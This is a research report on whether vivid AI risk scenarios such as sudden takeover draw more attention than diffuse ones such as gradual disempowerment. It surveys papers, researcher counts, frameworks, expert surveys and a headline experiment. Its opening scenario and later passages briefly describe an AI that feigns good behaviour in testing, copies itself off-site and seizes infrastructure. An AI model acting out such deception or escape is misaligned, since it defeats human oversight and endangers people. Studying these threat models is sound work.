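# Vividness, availability and the allocation of attention across AI risk scenarios

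## The AI risk scenarios that compete for attention

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) work with scenarios, which are accounts of how AI systems could cause serious harm. Researchers, forecasters and funders have to divide limited time and money among these scenarios. The scenarios differ in probability, in severity and in how easily people can picture them. This last difference could influence how much time and money each scenario gets, whether or not it should.

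Two scenarios illustrate the point, and both end in what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls permanent human disempowerment. People may remain numerous and prosperous, but they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to regain it.

In the first scenario, a company trains an AI system that plans better than its staff and finds software flaws that no human has noticed. The system behaves well during testing because it expects a better chance to take control later. One weekend it copies itself to outside servers. Within a month it controls the power grids, payment networks and weapons that governments would need to stop it, and people survive but must follow its orders.

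In the second scenario, firms hand more decisions to AI systems each year because their competitors do. Wages fall as a share of national income, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits. Elections continue, but ministers rely on AI advice they cannot check. After some decades, voters, workers and consumers can no longer change course, and nobody can identify when they lost that ability.

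The first account is easier to retell because it has a culprit, a sequence of events and a moment of defeat. Anyone retelling the second has to explain how wages, taxes and elections affect one another, and has no event to end on.

### The main families of scenario

The first account is an example of **sudden takeover**, in which AI systems seize decisive power from humans over days to months. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the usual reasoning, which owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system (one more capable than any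 human) given the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

A takeover does not have to kill anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

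In the late 2010s, most policy analysts sorted AI risks into **deliberate misuse** and **accidents**. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as making deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) or turning drones into mobile bombs. In an accident, the AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed a further category, **structural risk**, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors.

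Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for structural risk by asking whether the danger would have fallen much if one person had acted differently, for example if a malicious user had lost access or an engineer had taken more care. If not, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables forced states into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so contributed to the First World War, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI could create a similar risk in nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state locate another's hidden missiles, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, even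 if no AI system took part in the fighting.

These categories overlap. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague edges. The labels also suggest different things about blame. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, observed that people readily blame a manufacturer for an "accident" with its product, whereas "structural" suggests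 to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### Slow failure and its variants

In the same year, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described two alternatives to the standard picture of AI takeover, in which a malicious system surprises its creators. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), called that picture a stereotype.

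In the first scenario, "going out with a whimper", machine learning strengthens the pursuit of measurable goals more than the pursuit of what people want, because it improves systems by trial and error against a measurable target. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources. A police force that optimises its complaint figures may end up hiding its failures. People correct such problems until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct. Christiano expects the situation to be ambiguous along the way, because people would be getting richer, and he thinks there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

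The second, "going out with a bang", adds systems that seek influence. They gain it at first by being useful and appearing harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes automated systems to fail together, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. This variant builds slowly and ends suddenly, so it does not fit entirely into either of the two opening scenarios. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the point of no return as the point when people have handed most of the world's work to AI systems that are collectively stronger than humans and can prevent anyone from reversing the decision.

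Kasirzadeh states the contrast between fast and slow scenarios most formally. She writes about existential risk, meaning the possibility of human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes such a catastrophe. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The hypotheses differ in the source of the catastrophe (one superintelligent system, or many ordinary ones), how damage spreads (everywhere at once, or through particular sectors) and how the catastrophe develops (rapid acceleration in one direction, or a buildup of interacting disruptions). She compares the accumulative route to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up.

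She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that no earlier civilisation was so closely connected across the globe, and that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This makes a global collapse more plausible, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

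**Gradual disempowerment** differs from accumulative risk, although writers often group them together. Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, builds slowly but still ends in a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without one, even while the economy keeps growing.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator depends on guards who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues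 think this second, implicit source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

AI that does most human work better or more cheaply would weaken both sources. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. People whose work is no longer needed could not usefully strike, and without wages they would have little to spend as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble today's rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Where incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems would follow those incentives more effectively than humans do.

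Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to check another tends to move the problem from one to the other. If the state supports everyone whose job AI has taken, those people rely on it when it no longer depends on them. Companies can meanwhile spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. *Absolute* disempowerment means that they cannot secure even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. No stage of the argument requires an AI system to seek power, or several of them to coordinate.

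This is a conceptual argument with historical analogies and no probability estimate. Critics have disputed several parts of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared premise of such accounts. A reader who commented on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay about why people avoid the argument, expected AI to advance faster and power to end up in fewer hands, which would leave little room for a slow decline shared by everyone. The owners of AI companies might stay in control of them and keep the profits, which would seriously harm everyone else but would concentrate human power rather than remove it.

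### Vividness, salience and attention

Terms from psychology help describe how these scenarios compete. *Vividness* is the degree to which a scenario is concrete, easy to picture and able to stir emotion. In this report, the opposite of a vivid risk is a *diffuse* one, whose harm spreads over so many causes, places or years that no single event represents it. *Salience* is the degree to which something draws attention, whether or not it deserves it. Vivid things are usually salient, but a dry claim can also become salient if newspapers repeat it every day.

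The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just seen a film about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of their next flight. Because of this habit, which psychologists have studied in experiments, an AI risk scenario with a good plot may seem more probable than it is.

*Attention* means the time, money, research and forecasting effort that a person or community spends on a scenario, which may not match how likely they think it is. A researcher may consider gradual disempowerment more likely than takeover and still work on takeover because, of the two, only takeover offers well-defined experiments. Another reader of the same essay gave this as the main reason the slow scenarios are neglected, saying that they seemed vaguer and others "more shovel-ready". Someone can also devote a career to a danger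 they think is improbable, because it would be so bad.

Events can redirect attention without changing anybody's beliefs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a fictional scenario, set around 2049, in which governments repeatedly send emergency relief to visibly collapsing industries but do nothing as people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. The scenario is not evidence about real governments, but the officials in it could know about the slower problem and still never get to it.

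An *attentional skew* is the difference *a* − *a\**, where *a* is the share of effort a scenario receives and *a\** is the share it would receive if effort went where it did the most good. Counting papers or grants measures only *a*. The ideal share, *a\**, depends on the scenario's probability and severity, how much progress is possible, and how much work others are already doing. Suppose a funder thinks gradual disempowerment is twice as likely as sudden takeover but spends nine tenths of its budget on takeover. This is a skew only if moving some of the money would do more good.

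### Vivid and diffuse, present and future, existential and limited

Public arguments about AI risk often divide the risks differently. Kasirzadeh describes a debate that separates existential risks from "social" ones such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. She cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". The examples below show that both present, limited harms and future, existential ones can be either vivid or diffuse.

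| Example | Ease of picturing | Timing | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose face appears in a fabricated video | Vivid | Present | Limited |
| Loss of privacy as data collection gets cheaper | Diffuse | Present | Limited |
| Sudden takeover | Vivid | Future | Existential |
| Gradual disempowerment | Diffuse | Mostly future | Existential |

Critics who think that existential scenarios crowd out present harms would move effort from takeover to the victims of deepfakes, while those who think that vivid scenarios crowd out diffuse ones would move effort from both to privacy and gradual disempowerment.

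Vividness also depends partly on how an author tells the story. To illustrate accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have worn society down before a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. The blackout is as easy to picture as any takeover. With deepfakes, the harm to one victim is vivid, while the general loss of trust in recordings, to which every fabricated video adds a little, is diffuse. Adding detail to make the slow scenarios concrete also makes them less likely to happen as described, since, as Christiano remarked, any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

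### Three questions about the division of effort

Kulveit and colleagues state that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, and Kasirzadeh calls for equal attention to how social risks compound. These authors advocate for the scenarios they consider neglected, so their statements do not establish that attention is skewed, and an unequal division may be the right one. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that strongly supports the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that other failures could come earlier, faster and more dramatically. Christiano wrote that fast enough progress would move his own expectations towards the stereotype he had criticised.

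If attention is skewed, it may not be anyone's fault. Some readers who replied to the essay on avoidance said that people had judged the scenario unlikely from a short summary, or had no time for a long argument in unfamiliar terms. A person can have good reasons for either and still contribute to a poor overall result.

The third question is how to correct a skew in attention. Kulveit and colleagues want new measurements, such as the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, which would make a slow process easier to see. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would bring in social scientists and historians, many of whom already study how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them.

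## Counting how much attention each scenario gets

Critics of AI safety research often complain that it concentrates on sudden takeover. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, similarly argue that the field focuses on misuse and existential risk and pays too little attention to jobs. They cite papers on persuasion, bioterrorism and rogue AI, which shows that such work exists but not how large a share of the field it makes up. Measuring that share requires a count, and the result depends heavily on what is counted.

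| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | A choice that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Finished, public work | Problems that are hard to turn into a paper | Whether a paper relevant to two scenarios counts for both |
| Full-time researchers | Sustained effort, published or not | People who study the problem under another name | Whether everyone at a safety organisation counts |
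| Grants | What funders chose to support | Companies' internal spending | How to divide a general grant among scenarios |
| Evaluations (tests of what an AI system can or will do) | Dangers specific enough to test | Harms that no single system causes | Which scenario a general ability belongs to |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangers a company has promised to act on | The effort behind each promise | Whether "loss of control" includes gradual loss |
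| Official lists and laws | Dangers that institutions recognise | Depth, since a mention can count as much as a chapter | How many categories share one scenario |
| Press coverage | What the public hears | Research that journalists ignore | Whether an article dismissing a risk counts |

Power concentration is the hardest case to classify. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company could use AI to seize power within months, or the owners of AI systems could gain power slowly as everyone else's labour loses its value. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment among the things its author wishes people understood better. Suppose 60 researchers work on takeover, 30 on power concentration and 10 on gradual disempowerment. Counting power concentration as a structural risk would raise that category's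 share of researchers from 10% to 40%.

The same choice affects how to read the priorities of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. It lists extreme power concentration and power-seeking AI among its core problems, but puts gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse of AI under "emerging priorities".

### Papers, researchers and grants

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) surveys one year of technical work. Its compilers processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and grouped about 800 links by research agenda. They spent only about two hours on each entry.

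The map cannot show whether takeover gets more attention than other scenarios, because Arb Research left most of the others out. It defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and it excludes misuse, policy and "indirect risk". It also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Any count of papers has this limitation, so if slow scenarios are harder to turn into experiments, the count will understate how much time people spend thinking about them.

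Within technical safety, some agendas clearly belong to the takeover scenario. Researchers in AI control, for example, look for ways to get useful work from a system that they assume is trying to get round its safety measures. Other agendas apply to several scenarios. Researchers in unlearning try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Removing knowledge of virology makes the model less useful to a terrorist, and removing knowledge of its own safety controls makes it less able to escape them. Arb Research estimates that unlearning occupies the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time staff, but that figure gives no basis for dividing them between misuse and takeover.

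The headcount that best supports the common complaint comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens of people on many other risks. Most alignment and control work addresses takeover, so these figures suggest that takeover has a large lead over most other extreme scenarios.

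The size of that lead depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's outputs during and after training. The teams that do this at AI companies also make the products more useful to customers, and excluding them could cut a total of 1,000 in half. Even on a generous definition, the safety teams are small. Arb Research estimates that at five large AI companies they make up less than 5% of all staff in the highest case and less than 1% in the lowest.

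Neither source gives a comparable headcount for gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours has a profile of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, which it labels "exploratory". The profile lists four organisations where someone might do relevant research, but does not estimate how many people already do. Anyone making that estimate would have to decide whether to count economists who study automation and political scientists who study states that depend on oil revenue. Much of their work bears on the scenario, but few of them would call it AI safety, and including them could turn a very small field into a large one.

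Neither Arb Research nor 80,000 Hours breaks funding down by scenario, and doing so would be difficult. For example, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funds both Arb Research's map and 80,000 Hours, and neither grant is tied to a single scenario.

### Evaluations and company frameworks

The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists papers by type of evaluation: 13 on autonomy (whether a system can complete long, complex tasks by itself), 11 on situational awareness and self-awareness, and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. Another 34 are listed under capability evaluations in general.

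An AI system would need both autonomy and awareness of its situation to take over. If papers on either topic count towards takeover, that scenario has 24 papers and weapons misuse has 6. However, tests of autonomy also indicate how soon AI could replace people in long projects, and such replacement is a central premise of gradual disempowerment. If the autonomy papers count towards that scenario instead, it has 13, takeover has 11 and weapons misuse has 6, so one defensible decision changes which scenario ranks first. The weapons figure is probably too low, since Arb Research set out to exclude misuse.

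Misuse gets more attention in company frameworks, the documents in which an AI company commits itself to precautions when its models reach certain levels of ability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Biological, chemical and hacking capabilities matter chiefly because people could misuse them, although a hostile AI system could use them too. Self-improvement is closer to the takeover scenario. The framework did not track dependence on AI or the loss of people's economic role.

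Other frameworks are broader. The one from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). But company frameworks are still a poor place to look for slow scenarios, because they apply when a particular model crosses a threshold, and gradual disempowerment could result from thousands of models that each stay below it.

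### Lists of risks and official documents

The AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects published classifications of AI risk and codes the risks they list under seven domains. Its fourth version, released in December 2025, contains over 1,700 coded risks. The percentages below describe the first version, from August 2024, which drew on 43 classifications.

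FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that AI system safety and failures appeared in 76% of those documents, socioeconomic and environmental harms in 73%, and discrimination and toxic content in 71%. Misinformation appeared in only 44% and human-computer interaction in 41%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Takeover has no special lead on this measure, because the domain that contains it, AI system safety and failures, also includes ordinary technical failures and is only slightly more common than present harms such as discrimination.

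These percentages are the share of documents that mention anything in a domain, so one sentence on energy use is enough for a document to count under socioeconomic and environmental harm. They are even harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, because the repository spreads its parts over several categories. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" comes under human-computer interaction, with 41% coverage, while power centralisation, inequality and the devaluation of human effort come under socioeconomic harm, with 73%. Quoting either figure as the attention this scenario receives would be misleading. A finer classification would help, and one of the nine frameworks added in December 2025 lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately.

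Laws and policies show a different pattern again. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how researchers used a language model to classify over 950 documents from a collection called AGORA. The most covered risks were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the results, warns against concluding from the governance failure result that lawmakers already pay close attention to a structural risk, because the language model did not understand the category well enough. Most of the documents are also proposals from the US government, so the results reveal little about other countries. An April 2026 update by CSET reports that the collection has grown to more than 1,000 documents, which does not by itself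 solve either problem.

Mentioning a risk is also much weaker than regulating it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, standards and similar instruments against 29 types of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument ignored the risk, 1 that it mentioned it, 2 that it contained some measures against it and 3 that it could enforce them. The average was 0.64. Economic and societal risks scored close to zero, although the MIT researchers had found socioeconomic harm in almost three quarters of risk classifications. One person assigned Franklin's scores, and the two sets of documents differ, but the contrast is large and is consistent with authors readily listing structural risks while lawmakers do little about them.

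The word "systemic" causes particular trouble in official documents because it can be mistaken for "structural". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, devotes its safety chapter to "systemic risks", the term EU law uses for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies that sign the code must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of these are forms of misuse, and gradual disempowerment is not on the compulsory list.

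The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses "systemic" in a sense closer to "structural". Of its eight sections on risk, four cover malicious use, two cover systemic risks (labour markets and human autonomy), one covers unreliable systems and one covers loss of control. By this count, malicious use gets the most attention, and systemic risks get twice as much as loss of control.

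Page counts can also mislead, because one chapter may apply to several scenarios. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which sets out research priorities, has a four-page chapter on control and a six-page chapter on societal resilience. The longer chapter covers monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response, and infrastructure for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). All of these would be useful in a sudden takeover as well as in a slow decline, so the two extra pages do not show that slow scenarios get more attention.

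### Public debate

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the influential Lex Fridman podcast, which consists largely of long interviews about technology. They found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, 120 employment and 98 human relationships.

Existential risk therefore came up more often than either of the other two topics, but slightly less often than both together. Among warnings alone, it had a clear lead. Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, compared with 65 for the other two topics combined. Another 87 were optimistic, which means much of the remaining discussion consisted of people rejecting the risk. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argued that catastrophic risks are overstated.

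The sample is a limited measure of press attention because one host chooses the guests and the questions, and existential risk is a wider category than sudden takeover. Koçak and colleagues set out to explain disagreement, not to measure news coverage. A count of newspaper articles by scenario would need to separate takeover from other existential risks, and warnings from rebuttals.

### What experts consider likely, severe or worth studying

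Counts of activity don't show which scenarios deserve attention. Expert surveys offer a partial check if their questions cover more than one scenario.

An early attempt was a 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They asked how likely various scenarios were, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The options included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, both of Christiano's scenarios, war and misuse. Respondents disagreed widely and were unsure of their own answers, and no scenario stood out as the most likely. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that specialists did not agree that classic takeover was the main danger even before the current generation of AI systems.

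Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% thought that human-level AI was too far away to worry about. Many did not know the arguments for takeover, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name.

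Field's questions concentrate on one kind of scenario, AI takeover. He asked respondents to rate nine statements, including ones on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and whether advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation. None of the nine concerned jobs, institutions or a slow loss of influence. The choice is understandable, because he drew the statements from interviews in which an earlier researcher presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. But it means the two clusters describe how experts think about takeover. Someone who regards AI as a controllable tool could still worry a great deal about gradual disempowerment, which does not require AI systems to have goals of their own.

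In a larger and more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about a wider range of risks, 24 types in all. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and then reconsider their answers after seeing the group's responses. MIT Sloan reports that the study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and asked about the next five years.

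*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the results, lists the five risks with the most severe expected harm: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation are structural risks, so experts do not regard such risks as minor. The category closest to takeover, AI systems pursuing unintended goals, is not among the five. "Dangerous capabilities" could contribute to a takeover, but one expert quoted in the summary discussed them in terms of catastrophic misuse.

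Even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Three of these are diffuse. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are well placed to capture its benefits.

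This ranking does not show which existential scenario is most likely. In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and damage on that scale is far short of permanent human disempowerment. By that definition, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The short period also lowers the ranking of any process that would take decades and of takeover by systems that do not exist yet.

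Experts answer differently when asked what to work on. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability (how much progress is possible). Multiplying the two ratings gave a "promise" score out of 25. Monitoring of AI agents, for instance, scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions among many AI systems, which is closer to structural risk, also ranked highly.

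Because each score is importance multiplied by tractability, a problem with the maximum importance of 5 but a tractability of 2 would score only 10, well below monitoring of agents. A respondent could therefore consider a slow scenario the greatest danger and still rank research on it low. Some of the scores appear to come from as few as four ratings. The survey covered technical research, so competition policy and labour law were not among the options.

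### When a low count indicates a skew

A low count does not by itself show that attention is skewed. If gradual disempowerment has tens of researchers and takeover has a thousand, both could still have too few. David Duvenaud co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment and might be expected to want more effort moved to it. But he has said that treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, remain "under-funded in absolute terms". He added that the two problems may call for different skills. Someone trained to test language models for deception may have little to offer on the taxation of AI companies, so moving that person could change both counts without reducing either risk.

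## Testing whether attention to one risk comes at another's expense

Critics of AI safety research often argue that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. This **distraction argument** is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could support or refute it. A count of how people divided their attention is not enough to test it, because the count doesn't show how they would have divided their attention if one scenario had been less prominent.

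### Three versions of the argument

The best-known argument that attention to one AI risk comes at another's expense dates from 2023, when *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises their two reasons. The first is that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI and investors to fund it, while weakening calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of what the risks are.

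Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They define it as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. On that view, even a 1% chance of catastrophe outweighs any present harm once it is multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future generations. They also point to institutional influence through funding and staffing. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme also placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

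El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the broadest claim. He separates "observable" risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from "speculative" ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that confusing the two sends funding to the wrong problems, lets dominant companies escape antitrust and privacy rules by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but measures none of them. He also bases his case for calling AI takeover speculative on what AI systems had failed to do by November 2025, and such claims can go out of date quickly.

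These versions need different tests. A survey could show whether the public has become less worried about present harms, but not whether a foundation or a senator's office has neglected them.

### Replies to the argument

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answered the *Nature* editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. A threat to everyone alive calls for far more caution, and Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on what is acceptable. He therefore places the heavier burden of proof on people who want to set existential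 risk aside, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to meet it.

Price considers the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI catastrophe deserves no attention, but attention to a deserving risk can still come at another risk's expense. Price accepts that finite time and money force choices. He recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together, because regulators have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later options. He leaves open the empirical question of how much the two kinds of work overlap.

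Swoboda and colleagues test the causal claim by examining four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future systems. For each, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, and it could also explain the growing worry. Technology executives already had power and resources, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries used theirs to downplay risks.

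The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, although it allows for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data addresses present harms but might do nothing to reduce existential risk. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The main weakness in that reasoning is that much of the evidence shows only that attention to present harms held steady or grew. Interest in AI of every kind was growing at the time, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the talk of catastrophe.

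### An experiment with headlines

An experiment can deal with this problem by comparing people who have read about catastrophe with similar people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

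Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would come from the subject rather than the writing. The rewriting may also have removed some of the vivid detail that makes a takeover story memorable.

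Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For the capability question, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

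The table shows how reading existential headlines changed the average ratings. The P values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
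| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Only one of the seven estimates showed a fall, in the rating of impact in the second study, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated that question with a larger sample, the estimate was slightly positive. The published figures for the repeat imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely.

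Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the third study, they thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) treats this result as a refutation of the distraction argument, which is too strong. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly. Some of the surveys included rankings, which do force a choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness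 to present ones.

### Finite pools of worry and attention

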